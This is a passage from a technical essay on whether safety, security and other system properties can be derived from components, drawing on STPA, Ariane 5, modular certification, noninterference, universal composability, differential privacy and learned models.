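- gives it too early, too late or out of order, or
- stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

In the last step, they look for scenarios in which this could happen.

One dangerous command for a lander is to disable the thruster. In *STPA Introduction*, a later version of his slides, Thomas (2024) considers a computer that gives this command in the air because its internal model wrongly places the spacecraft on the ground. The resulting constraint is that the computer must not disable the thruster before touchdown. Engineers could satisfy it by stopping the legs from sending signals while they unfold, or by making the software ignore those signals. They could not have derived either requirement from the legs or the software alone.

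If the hospital will accept at most one collision in 1,000 days, its robot may stray only once in 200 days, or once in 100,000 trips, which is a tenth as often as the present robot strays. Alternatively, the hospital could keep the present robot and run it at times when people are within reach only 2 per cent of the time.

Crnkovic and colleagues also recommend working from the top down for safety. They see a disadvantage in starting with ready-made parts, because the parts' fixed properties add new constraints to the design, which may reduce safety. But safety can increase if engineers identify those constraints and relate them to the needs of the whole system. A reliability figure from earlier products may also make the safety prediction more accurate.

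Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's position to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They count results on benchmarks for bias, safety or alignment as properties of a component, the model. A refusal rate measured on the model alone would also be a component property. They consider good results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety, even when one large model performs most of the system's functions. They count the people who operate an AI system and the organisation that deploys it as part of the system.

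One of their examples closely resembles Ariane 5. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem of its 737 MAX had worked successfully in a military tanker. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the 737 MAX, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. Another example is a model that hospitals in the United States used to choose patients for extra care. The model used patients' past costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and it could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

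Kroll and colleagues argue from selected accidents, most of them in other industries. These cases show that a good component can be part of a harmful system, but they cannot show how often this happens or how much a good benchmark result should raise confidence in the system.

### Writing the surroundings down

Car makers buy thousands of parts from suppliers and cannot practically repeat all the safety work for every vehicle. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, therefore allows a "safety element out of context". *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) describes this as a safety-related part that a supplier develops for an assumed context instead of a particular vehicle.

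The supplier writes down the context it assumes for the part, derives safety requirements from the hazards that could arise there, and collects evidence that the part meets them. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) distinguishes assumptions of use, such as time limits and protective mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, from assumptions of environment, such as electrical characteristics and communication protocols. A safety manual tells the car maker how to install, configure and test the part. The car maker must then establish that the assumptions hold in its vehicle. If they do not, it must analyse the impact, according to *Certify the Uncertified* (2022).

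Suppliers word their safety claims to reflect this dependence on the surroundings. Texas Instruments describes one hardware component as a safety element out of context that "aids in achieving" a certain safety level, leaving the rest to the buyer. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, an association of German electrical manufacturers, reserves the word "safe" for software that meets specific safety requirements under stated conditions.

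*Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022), a study of driverless vehicles in factories, gives a template for such claims: if a condition holds, then a component shall provide a property with a stated confidence. For Ariane's inertial unit, the contract might have read:

*If the horizontal value stays between −32,768 and 32,767 while the alignment software runs, the unit shall provide correct orientation data.*

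An engineer who knew Ariane 5's planned flight path could have calculated that the condition was false. Lions and his colleagues recommended a mandatory declaration of such limits for every mission-critical device. A contract could also have saved the Mars Polar Lander. Its software depended on the condition that the legs send signals only on landing, which nobody who knew the legs could have guaranteed.

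The car industry has found this difficult. Participants in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) reported that car makers still needed to see the full design and safety argument of any safety-critical part they bought. They wanted to treat such parts as closed boxes with contracts, but no standard for exchanging contracts had emerged. Configurable parts add to the work. A part with 20 on-off settings has more than a million possible configurations, and the supplier should verify every one or justify leaving some out.

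### Certifying aircraft software in pieces

Regulators certify an aircraft as a whole. In *Modular Certification* (2001, revised 2002), John Rushby examines whether they could certify its software in pieces. He first concludes that the most general version of this idea is infeasible.

His example is Concorde's tyres. In normal operation, a tyre affects the rest of the aircraft through its contact with the runway and the heat it gives off after the wheels retract. An engineer could list these connections and test the tyre against them. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, which no description of the normal connections would include. This danger might not exist on an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere.

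Rushby therefore considers a narrower problem, in which several software functions share computers in a known aircraft. For example, one program might control an engine and another its thrust reverser, which helps the aircraft slow down after landing. Engineers certify each program within that aircraft, using assumptions about the other program instead of its code. They then show that each program satisfies the assumptions made about it.

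This reasoning is circular. If each program is guaranteed to behave properly only as long as the other does, both could misbehave without either violating its guarantee. Rushby points to a rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan that avoids the problem. In essence, the engineer has to show that neither program can be the first to misbehave.

Certification also requires each program to have guarantees for abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Rushby arranges these guarantees in levels. At level 0, the engine program might send fresh data to the reverser program. At level 1, it might send nothing but still control the engine, while the reverser stays closed. If a fault reduces the engine program to level 1, the reverser program may drop to level 1 too, but neither may then cause the other to drop to level 2.

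All this assumes that a faulty program can affect others only by sending bad data or doing its own job badly. Engineers cannot rely on a faulty program to leave other programs' memory alone, so the shared computer system has to enforce the separation, which Rushby calls partitioning.

Rushby's proposal is compatible with the claim that safety belongs to systems, which he accepts in a talk with the same title (Rushby 2002). His argument takes the aircraft into account throughout, and he considers it unworkable to certify control software separately from the function it controls. Partitioning also leaves physical connections in place, so two programs that exchange no data can still affect each other if one heats a tank that the other cools. Rushby's *Modular Certification Research Activities* lists such "coupling through the plants" (the equipment that the software controls) as a topic for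 research. The 2001 report is also a proposal that leaves practical application for later work.

### Assumptions that nobody thought of

A contract can contain only the conditions that someone has thought to include. Ariane's engineers had once known at least part of the missing condition. They found seven variables that could cause a conversion error, but protected only four to limit the load on the computer. They judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The partners agreed, but the source code did not record the reason, so outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it. Lions and his colleagues recommended identifying every such implicit assumption and checking it against the equipment's limits.

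That would not be enough for a danger like the Concorde tyre, where the difficulty is thinking of the connection at all. Rushby and Shankar's *Assurance for Complex Systems* describes assurance as demonstrating that "everything has been anticipated", but no one can check a list of assumptions against dangers that nobody has imagined.

Engineers can reduce the number of assumptions they need. Rushby notes that some functions can remain safe whatever the other components do, even if those components appear to behave maliciously. Engineers can also limit the damage without knowing the cause. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way it might sink. Two of the Ariane inquiry's recommendations take this approach. Switching off the alignment software at lift-off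 would have saved the flight even if nobody had calculated the new rocket's horizontal velocity, and a unit that kept sending its best estimates after an error might also have saved it.

However, protective measures introduce their own assumptions. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an additional safety feature. In 1966, the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

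## Security: how the definition decides the class

Security engineers have to allow for deliberate harm as well as accidents. Crnkovic and colleagues divide security into confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure, and integrity, the absence of improper changes to a system's state. They write that engineers can test and analyse confidentiality and integrity on the whole system and its architecture but not on components, and cannot derive them automatically from component attributes. Their table lists security under two combinations of classes.

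They consider this apparent from the definitions, and they are right about these definitions. Whether a disclosure is unauthorised depends on who is allowed to know what, and nobody can learn that by examining a component. But confidentiality, like availability, is a broad property, and researchers have defined several exact versions of it. Some of these compose, and most of the results on the oldest version were at least ten years old when the 2005 chapter appeared.

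### Secret inputs and public outputs

On a computer that serves both secret and public users, one danger is a Trojan horse, a program that looks useful but tries to pass a secret user's information to an accomplice with only public access. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference to address this danger. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explains noninterference as a test. Deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs and running the system again must leave the public outputs unchanged. A printer that shows public users a busy status whenever a secret document is printing fails the test.

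The test works only for systems whose inputs determine their outputs. For other systems, a looser version requires that public users can never use what they see to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each satisfy a version of noninterference while the system formed by connecting them does not. Brackin and his colleagues, including McCullough, give a simple example. Component A receives secret messages and sends any number of its own. At some point it announces "stop" and publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages received and sent was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the inputs. If A reports "even", it could have received three messages and sent an odd number, or received four and sent an even number.

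Component B does the same, except that it waits for A's "stop" before reporting. The two are connected so that each one's outgoing secret messages go to the other. If *s* secret messages pass between them, and *a* and *b* reach A and B from outside, then A reports whether *s* + *a* is odd or even, and B reports the same for *s* + *b*. The reports agree if *a* + *b* is even and differ if it is odd. Anyone who sees both reports therefore learns whether the number of secret messages from outside was odd or even.

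On its own, each component hides its inputs behind a number that the public user doesn't know. Once connected, the two components use the same number, so comparing their reports cancels it out. The leak here is a single bit, but Brackin and colleagues warn that combining several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one.

### Which connections keep secrets

In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) found a common form for several such properties. Two possible histories of a system, each a complete record of its inputs and outputs, can be spliced by joining the secret part of one to the public part of the other. The properties differ in which spliced histories must also be possible. The table shows whether an assembly of two components keeps a property that both have.

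| Property | Histories that must also be possible | Side by side | In a chain | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | All secret events of one history with all public events of another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Any history with all its secret events removed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | Secret inputs of one history with all public events of another; secret outputs may change | Yes | Yes | Not always |
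| Generalized noninference | Any history with its secret inputs removed; secret outputs may change | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Components A and B have only the last two properties. They lack the first two because a report of "odd" requires at least one secret message. They would still be secure together if connected in a chain, because B's outgoing messages would go somewhere other than A, so B would have a hidden number of its own.

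According to McLean, feedback causes trouble because these properties require certain histories to be possible, and feedback rules histories out. Each component must repeatedly accept the other's output, and few histories satisfy both. Zakinthinos and Lee later proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved under composition without feedback, and they also gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it with feedback.

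Connecting components in a feedback loop can create a leak. In an example of McCullough's that McLean analyses, two components process secret requests and sometimes report publicly that they have nothing to cancel. If they work fast enough, neither leaks anything by itself. When they are connected in a loop and a Trojan horse blocks all secret requests, both report having nothing to cancel 25 per cent of the time. If it floods them with requests, they never both report this, because one of them always holds a request. An accomplice who watches the reports can read the two states as 0 and 1. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per signal, though his probabilities give 0.16.

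The same problem arises when a supplier's update removes some of a component's possible histories. If A's supplier changes it so that it never sends secret messages, the new version still does only things the old one could have done, so a buyer who checks it against the old specification will find nothing wrong. But A's report now directly reveals whether the number of secret inputs was odd or even.

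McCullough also found a stronger property that any connection preserves, which he called restrictiveness in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990). It requires, among other things, that a secret input followed at once by a public input have the same effect on later public outputs as the public input alone. B fails this condition because a secret message just before "stop" changes its report and leaves no time for another message to compensate.

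A system can be restrictive even if some of its components are hostile. A program that receives nothing above its own secrecy level and sends nothing below it is restrictive, whatever else it does. Engineers therefore need to prove restrictiveness only for the components that handle both higher and lower secrecy levels.

These stronger properties exclude some systems. Restrictiveness applies only to components that accept every input at any time, since a refusal could convey information. Separability doesn't allow public events to affect secret ones, so a system could not record public users' actions in an audit file and send it over a secret channel. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, objected that composable properties may demand too much of components, and proposed taking the actual connections between components into account.

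The composition rules also work in only one direction. If every part is restrictive, the whole is too, but a whole with a leaky part may still be secure, for example if no public user can see that part's outputs.

### Comparing a protocol with an ideal service

Cryptographers often design protocols for networks full of other protocols they know nothing about. A protocol here is a set of programs that several parties run while exchanging messages. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) defines security for this setting by comparing a protocol with an ideal service.

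For a sealed-bid auction, the ideal service is an incorruptible auctioneer who collects the bids in private and announces the winner. The real protocol replaces the auctioneer with messages between the participants. It is secure if, for every attack on it, some attack on the ideal auctioneer has the same effects, so that no observer has more than a negligible chance of telling the two situations apart.

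The observer, which Canetti calls the environment, stands for everything outside the protocol, including its users and any other protocols. It chooses the parties' inputs, sees their outputs, and can exchange information with the attacker at any time. In an earlier definition, the observer acted only before the protocol started and after it finished. Some protocols that satisfied that definition were insecure when two copies ran at the same time.

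This can happen in an auction where bidders post encrypted bids and reveal them later. With some kinds of encryption, a rival could, without learning either amount, turn a copy of someone's encrypted bid into an encryption of a bid £1 higher and win every time. With an ideal auctioneer, no one could base a bid on another that they had not seen. An observer who noticed the rival always finishing £1 ahead could therefore tell the real protocol from the ideal one, so the protocol fails Canetti's test.

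Under the composition theorem, if a designer replaces the ideal service in a larger system with a protocol that passes the test, the attacker gains nothing that was not already possible with the ideal service, except with negligible probability. This remains true when many copies run at once alongside protocols the designer doesn't know about, even if the attacker coordinates attacks on all of them.

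An observer's advantage in detecting several replacements together is at most the sum of the advantages for each one. If a designer replaces ten ideal services one after another, and no observer can detect any single replacement with an advantage of more than one in a billion, then no observer can detect the combined change with an advantage of more than ten in a billion.

The engineer had to specify the state of the surroundings, *E*, in the formula for safety. Canetti's theorem needs no such input because the definition of security already covers every environment within the model. The maker of the delivery robot could not define safety this way, since no useful robot is harmless in every possible building.

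This strength makes the definition hard to satisfy. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in 2001 that two parties who share only a communication channel cannot even build a universally composable commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002), in *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, avoided this limit by assuming a common reference string, which is data that an honest process generates and everyone receives.

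Whoever generates the string may be able to open every envelope if they secretly keep a matching key. The constructions also assume that certain computing problems are hard, so a fast way of solving them would remove the guarantee. The basic theorem treats copies of a protocol as independent, but copies that use the same string share a part. Canetti points to later extensions of the theorem for such cases.

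### Privacy losses that add up

Differential privacy limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully.

Differential privacy addresses a problem of composition. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer who can see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The employer can't learn anything about a particular employee from the number alone. But if the number rises on the day someone joins the company, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving prenatal care.

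The remedy is to add random noise to each answer. Let *x* and *x*′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them leaves out a particular person's record. An analysis *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible answer *y*,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] / Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *y*] ≤ e^ε.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0, the answers would be equally likely with or without the person's record, so they would reveal nothing about that person but would be useless as statistics. At ε = 0.5, no answer can be more than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely in one case as in the other. The answers could then raise someone's confidence that the record was included from 50 per cent to at most 62 per cent.

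The basic composition rule is that losses add. If the analyses use independent noise, the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. The ratio for the set is therefore the product of the separate ratios, and

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ × … × e^εₖ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ).

Four analyses at ε = 0.5 thus cost at most 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2:

| Analyses at ε = 0.5 | Total ε, at most | Largest ratio | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
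|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 98% |

Differential privacy is a confidentiality property that composes almost like memory. An engineer needs one number per component, ε, and can add subtotals. Steinke compares the total to a budget that designers divide among the parts of a system. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, or 2.8 people at ε = 0.5. Publishing four such counts brings the total to 2. To keep the total at 0.5, the designer can give each count a quarter of the budget (ε = 0.125), which increases the noise to about 11 people per count.

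As with memory, the sum is an upper limit, and the true total depends on how much the counts overlap. Steinke shows that the full loss of 2 can occur if one person's record can raise all four counts. If the counts cover separate age groups, so each record affects only one, the total loss is 0.5.

Even in the worst case, the full loss is rare. It requires the noise to be positive in every count, which has a 1 in 16 chance for four counts and a chance of less than one in a million for twenty. A relaxed definition therefore ignores events whose probability is below some tiny value δ. *Advanced Composition* (Smith, 2025) explains that under this definition the limit on the loss grows only with the square root of the number of analyses, so 100 times as many analyses raise the limit roughly 10 times. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) derives the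 exact worst-case privacy loss for a series of queries, even if each query depends on earlier answers.

The rule requires independent noise. If a programmer adds the same random number to Monday's count and Tuesday's, each release is still private by itself, but subtracting one from the other gives the exact change in the count. A and B failed in the same way, because both components masked their secrets with the same unknown number.

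### One word, several classes

Security falls into different classes under different definitions. Generalized noninterference is architecture-related because assessing it requires knowing whether the connections form a loop. Restrictiveness is close to directly composable, provided that every component accepts all inputs. Privacy loss is too, if each component answers a fixed number of questions. If users can ask any number of questions and each adds 0.5 to the loss, the total is usage-dependent. A designer can make it directly composable again by having each component stop answering when its loss reaches a set limit, much as a fixed limit on each component's memory makes it possible to add up memory use again.

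For integrity, McLean notes that one can require untrusted inputs not to affect what trusted users see. This is noninterference with the labels swapped, so his composition results also apply to integrity.

Crnkovic and colleagues could accept all this, since they say that people invent properties and their definitions. They are also partly right that nobody can derive confidentiality "automatically", because proving that a component is restrictive takes skilled work. But for restrictiveness and differential privacy, engineers prove something about each component and then combine the results, so the claim that they can analyse confidentiality only at the level of the system is wrong for these two definitions.

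Composability alone doesn't make a definition good. Components that never send anything keep every secret, alone or assembled, but they are useless. An engineer still has to check whether the definition covers what users want to protect.

### Attackers outside the model

One objection to these definitions is that they gain their precision by leaving out real attackers. McLean's properties concern only which histories are possible, not how probable they are. A system can satisfy them even if it publicly shows a 1 in 99 per cent of cases when the secret is 1 and in 1 per cent of cases when it is 0, which gives the secret away almost every time. Differential privacy limits what the published answers reveal, but does not stop a thief from copying the original data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) also warns of "privacy hazards" that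 arise when developers put the mathematics into practice. For instance, the way a computer rounds its random numbers can reveal more than the theory allows.

An exact definition of security may omit some attacks, but it states what the attacker can see and do, so anyone can check whether a real attacker could do more. "Absence of unauthorised disclosure" omits nothing, so nobody can finish checking whether a system meets it. Researchers can also extend an exact definition once they know what is missing. For example, Canetti's framework can represent leaks through side channels, such as a device's power consumption, by letting the attacker send a special message that makes a party reveal the leaked information.

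This reply is sound, but someone still has to think of power consumption to notice that a definition omits it, as with the limits of Ariane's software.

Extending a definition can also change an attribute's class. Suppose a public task needs 4 ms and shares a processor with a secret task that has priority, needs 3 ms, and runs only sometimes. Nothing leaks under a definition that covers only what public users receive, not when they receive it. But users who time the responses can tell whether the secret task ran, because their task then takes 7 ms instead of 4. They couldn't tell this way if the tasks ran on separate processors. Once the definition includes timing, secrecy therefore depends on how the components share the hardware, and it changes from directly composable to architecture-related.

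## Whether the classes are distinct, and other ways of sorting properties

If changing a definition can move secrecy into another class, the classes may not mark lasting differences between attributes. Crnkovic and colleagues say that a good classification should have a place for every case and that each case should fit in only one class. They concede that nobody can formally prove or refute that their scheme meets the first requirement. The scheme clearly fails the second, because they found many properties that combine several classes. Their evidence is a questionnaire and a table of combinations.

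### Twelve researchers and 61 attributes

Larsson asked twelve researchers five questions about each attribute, one per class. The first three were whether the attribute can be analysed for the assembly given the same attribute of the components, given that attribute and the architecture, or given several different attributes of the components. The last two were whether it is necessary to know the usage profile and whether it is necessary to know about the environment.

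The researchers also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5, and Larsson discarded answers rated 0 or 1. If 60 per cent of the researchers agreed on yes or on no, he took that as the result. The 2005 chapter speaks of almost 100 properties, but the thesis gives results for 61:

| Class | Agreed that it applies | Agreed that it does not | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly composable | 21 | 14 | 26 |
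| Architecture-related | 56 | 2 | 3 |
| Derived | 17 | 23 | 21 |
| Usage-dependent | 16 | 29 | 16 |
| Environment-dependent | 20 | 14 | 27 |

The researchers agreed on 95 per cent of attributes for the architecture-related class, but on only 57 per cent for the directly composable class and 56 per cent for the environment-dependent class.

The 60 per cent threshold is low for so few people. For most attributes, nine to eleven answers remained after Larsson removed the unsure ones. With ten answers, a split of six to four is enough. If ten people answered by tossing coins, at least six would agree about 75 per cent of the time. With nine or eleven people, enough would agree slightly more than half the time. Agreement on 56 or 57 per cent of attributes is therefore about what guessing would produce. The 66 per cent for derived properties is little better, and only the figures for architecture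 and perhaps usage (74 per cent) stand out.

Even the agreement about architecture may be partly due to how the questions were worded. Anyone who can analyse an attribute from the components alone can also analyse it when given the architecture, so someone who answers yes to the first question will almost automatically answer yes to the second. The researchers called 21 attributes directly composable, and they also called 19 of those architecture-related, including memory footprint. The definition of a directly composable property is strict because of the word "only", which the first question left out.

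The researchers were not very sure of their answers, rating their confidence at 2 or lower for about 60 per cent of them. They did not agree more on the attributes they were more confident about. Larsson thinks the descriptions of the attributes may have been inadequate. His thesis describes security, for example, as the availability of mechanisms that control or protect programs and data. An engineer can list such mechanisms component by component, which may be why the researchers called security directly composable. Someone who thought of security as the absence of leaks would probably have answered differently.

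Larsson's own classification, which he made with the definitions in mind, matched 67 per cent of the researchers' answers. A survey like this can test whether people apply the scheme consistently from short descriptions alone, and these researchers mostly did not. It can't establish which class an attribute belongs to. For example, finding out whether memory use depends on the connections between components requires calculation, even if every respondent agrees on the answer.

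### Eight examples for 26 combinations

Five classes allow 26 combinations of two or more: ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four, and all five together. Crnkovic and colleagues list them all, give examples for eight, and mark the other 18 as never seen in practice. Security appears twice, so the eight examples cover seven attributes. The researchers' answers match the table for none of them:

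| Attribute | Classes in the 2005 table | Classes that the researchers agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Directly composable, architecture | Architecture, environment |
| Timeliness | Architecture, derived | Architecture, usage, environment |
| Reliability | Architecture, usage | Directly composable, architecture, usage, environment |
| Responsiveness | Directly composable, architecture, usage | Architecture, derived, environment |
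| Security | Usage, environment; also architecture, derived, usage | Directly composable, architecture |
| Safety | Derived, usage, environment | Architecture, usage, environment |
| Cost | Directly composable, architecture, derived, environment | Architecture |

Safety is the most telling case because the researchers agreed on all five questions about it and put it in a combination that the 2005 table marks as never seen. They put accessibility, timeliness, correctness and integrity in the same combination. Unlike the table, they rightly counted architecture among the things safety depends on.

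The table also conflicts with the text around it. Crnkovic and colleagues write that a derived property cannot by definition be directly composable, and that combining "directly composable" with usage or environment is not feasible. These rules exclude 14 of the 26 combinations, but the table gives examples for two of those 14, responsiveness and cost.

Taken literally, the definitions also prevent a directly composable property from being architecture-related, because it depends only on the components' values for that property. This makes scalability a third contradiction. Timeliness has a similar problem, because an architecture-related property depends on one property of the components and a derived property depends on several.

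### Reading the classes as a list of inputs

Most of these contradictions disappear if the scheme is read as a list of the inputs that a calculation may need. A single general formula then covers every class:

*P* = f(*P*(c), *Q*(c), SA, *U*, *E*).

*P*(c) stands for the components' values for the property itself, *Q*(c) for their other properties, SA for the architecture, *U* for the usage profile and *E* for the environment. An input belongs on a property's list if changing it alone can change the result. The architecture is on the list for response time, for example, because rearranging the same components can change how long a job takes.

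Responsiveness is no longer hard to classify. It depends on the components' response times, how they connect and what users ask for. Reliability needs the components' reliabilities, the architecture and the usage profile. Timeliness needs execution times, periods and the arrangement of the tasks. The list for safety includes the other four inputs but not *P*(c), because a component has no safety of its own outside a stated context. The two rows for security can both be right if they refer to different definitions. "Directly composable" becomes the special case in which *P*(c) is the only item on the list.

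Under this reading, the scheme no longer sorts properties into separate groups. Five inputs allow 31 different lists, and if the researchers were right about architecture, nearly every property's list includes it. Larsson's thesis partly avoids this problem by marking one class as dominant for most attributes. For reliability, the dominant class is usage, with architecture second. But the most important input can differ between systems. If every run passes through the same components, for example, usage no longer affects how often each component runs.

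A list also doesn't measure how hard a formula is to find, since one with several inputs may be easier to find than one with a single input. The list isn't always unique either, because a task's priority can fall under *Q*(c) or SA. The calculation is the same either way, so the choice mainly affects who has to supply the priority.

### Where to look, and which value to trust

The scheme has competitors that answer different questions. Preiss, a co-author of the 2005 chapter, sorted properties in his thesis by where a designer should look first for their cause:

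| Kind of property | Example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The shipping weight of a cash machine | The components |
| Functional | Depositing money | The process in which components work together |
| Extra-functional | Requiring authorisation before paying out cash | The process or the structure |
| Conceptual | Ease of modification | Often the structure |

An extra-functional property, in this sense, is one that designers add to a function. A cash machine needs to authorise a user before paying out money or showing a balance, but not before letting them choose a language. The designers might implement authorisation as a separate server that several functions can share.

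Preiss's division cuts across the five classes. A cash machine's weight and a car's acceleration time are both physical properties, but the first is the sum of the parts' weights, while the second depends on weight, tyre friction and engine power. His scheme is more useful than the five classes for deciding what to redesign, but less useful for deciding what to measure. It helps least with conceptual properties, which include anything that someone finds worth defining, such as his example of the set of products that failed to break even within two years. He offers no general way to trace conceptual properties to the parts.

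Sentilles starts from a different problem. One property of a component often has several values at once. In her example, a component must finish within 20 ms. An early analysis gives 15 ms, a simulation 17 ms, measurements 19 ms and a safe static analysis 22 ms. (A static analysis examines a program without running it, and a safe one never gives a figure below the true maximum.) Three of the four values meet the requirement, and all four can be valid. The longest test took 19 ms, so the true maximum could be anywhere from 19 to 22 ms. An engineer who kept only the latest value would lose this information.

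Sentilles stores with each value the conditions under which it holds, so that developers who reuse a component can tell which values still apply. She rejects a rule that would discard every value whose conditions are not fully met, because it would discard too much. Developers may instead knowingly reuse such a value with less confidence or with a safety margin. An assembly can also have both a value calculated from its parts and a direct estimate, which helps early in a project, before all the parts exist.

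An engineer can use her scheme to judge whether to trust an input, but it doesn't supply the composition function. Only ten of the 24 component technologies that Sentilles compares have any support for composing such properties, mostly timing and resource use.

Li and Liu, in *Ontology-Based Quality Attributes Prediction in Component-Based Development*, restate the five classes and call them unhelpful for their purpose. They predict a system's quality from how closely the components found in a catalogue match the buyer's requirements. Yet they leave out some attributes because these depend on the architecture or do not exist for a single component, which is the kind of decision the five classes support. They keep availability and base it on the vendor's tests and earlier users' feedback. That basis is doubtful because an assembly's availability also depends on how long the whole takes to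 repair.

### True of one part, or true of every part

An engineer often needs a yes or no rather than a number, such as whether a program can ever stop responding. Charpentier and Chandy (2000), in *Reasoning about Composition Using Property Transformers and Their Conjugates*, study two kinds of yes-or-no property that have very simple composition rules. A property is existential if the whole has it whenever at least one part does. It is universal if the whole has it whenever every part does. For any two systems *F* and *G* that can be joined into *F*∘*G*, a property *X* is

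- existential if *X*(*F*) or *X*(*G*) implies *X*(*F*∘*G*),
- universal if *X*(*F*) and *X*(*G*) together imply *X*(*F*∘*G*).

Charpentier and Chandy illustrate this with bags of coloured balls, where joining two systems means emptying both bags into one. "At least one ball is blue" is existential, "no ball is blue" is universal, and "exactly one ball is red" is neither, since two such bags together contain two red balls. Every existential property is also universal, because if it is enough for one part to have the property, it is also enough for all of them to have it.

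These rules hold for any components and any architecture that the model allows, so they are more general than an architecture-related formula. They also differ from direct composition. Memory use adds up, but "needs at most 10 MB" is not universal, because two components of 6 MB need 12 MB together. However, if the whole system needs at most 10 MB, so does every component, which Charpentier and Chandy call an all-components property. A designer can therefore reject a 12 MB component without calculating anything else.

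Many useful properties are neither existential nor universal. Charpentier (2002), in *An Approach to Composition Motivated by wp*, gives the example of "leads-to", a property in a logic for concurrent programs, which means that whenever one condition holds, another eventually holds. He proposes proving a stronger property of the component instead. For any property *X*, there is a weakest existential property that implies it, and a component has this stronger property exactly when every system containing the component has *X*.

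Suppose a designer wants every system that contains a certain bag to satisfy the rule that if there is a red ball, there are balls of at least two colours. Charpentier and Chandy show that the bag must contain at least one ball that is not red. One such ball is enough, because any red ball elsewhere then gives the system at least two colours. It is also necessary, because a bag with only red balls breaks the rule by itself, and an empty bag breaks it when joined to a bag of red ones.

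McCullough's restrictiveness plays a similar role in security, since it is stronger than noninterference and is preserved however components are connected. It also has similar drawbacks. The supplier has to do more work, which is worthwhile only if many systems reuse the component, and sometimes no component could meet the stronger requirement. For universal properties, the remedy is not always available, because some properties have no weakest universal version.

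A component can satisfy a conditional property more easily than an unconditional one. Charpentier and Chandy define a component as having the property "*X* guarantees *Y*" if every system that contains the component and has *X* also has *Y*. Such a property is always existential, whatever *X* and *Y* are. It holds in every system that contains the component, but is useful only in those that have *X*. Suppliers' contracts for safety-related parts have much the same form.

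Charpentier and Chandy (1999), in *Examples of Program Composition Illustrating the Use of Universal Properties*, note that the universal properties needed for a proof are often missing from the components' specifications, and that constructing them often takes creativity. In *Theorems about Composition* (2000), they say a component's specification should be abstract enough to allow reuse and hide detail, but not so abstract that it lacks the information needed to combine the component with others.

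### Components that learn from examples

All these schemes assume that somebody can state what a component does, but machine learning developers train a model on examples because they cannot write down rules for the task. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that this lack of specifications changes how engineers can divide a system into parts and affects reuse, testing and debugging.

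The "feature interactions" in their title are a familiar problem in ordinary software. One feature of a building's control system might turn on the sprinklers when it detects smoke, and another might shut off the water when it detects a wet floor. Each works well alone, but together they can let the building burn. An engineer can find this conflict by comparing the two rules. Kästner and colleagues consider the problem more severe when learned models are combined, partly because there may be no rules to compare.

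Suppose one model transcribes speech, another translates text, and each gets 95 per cent of sentences right. If the translator does equally well on the transcripts, both steps will be correct for between 90 and 95 per cent of sentences. But its developers may have tested it on edited text, while the transcripts have no punctuation. If the translator gets only 80 per cent of unpunctuated sentences right, the range falls to between 75 and 80 per cent. This is the familiar problem of deriving a usage profile for each component from the profile for the whole system.

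The missing specification makes the problem harder to solve. A program can check whether a list is sorted, so it is easy to test a sorting component on a million new lists. No complete rule separates right translations from wrong ones, so people may have to judge the results one at a time. A buyer who wants to know how the translator handles transcripts therefore has to pay for new judgements.

Learned models can still have specifications for some properties. If a model extracts dates from letters, an engineer can add a check that rejects anything that is not a valid date. The next component can then rely on receiving either a valid date or an error message. The check guarantees the form of the output, but not that the date is the one in the letter. For that, the engineer has only a success rate on a set of test letters, which is a usage-dependent property.

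Ordinary components also have incomplete specifications, but these normally state what the component should do. An engineer who buys a sorting component, for example, at least knows what counts as a correct result.

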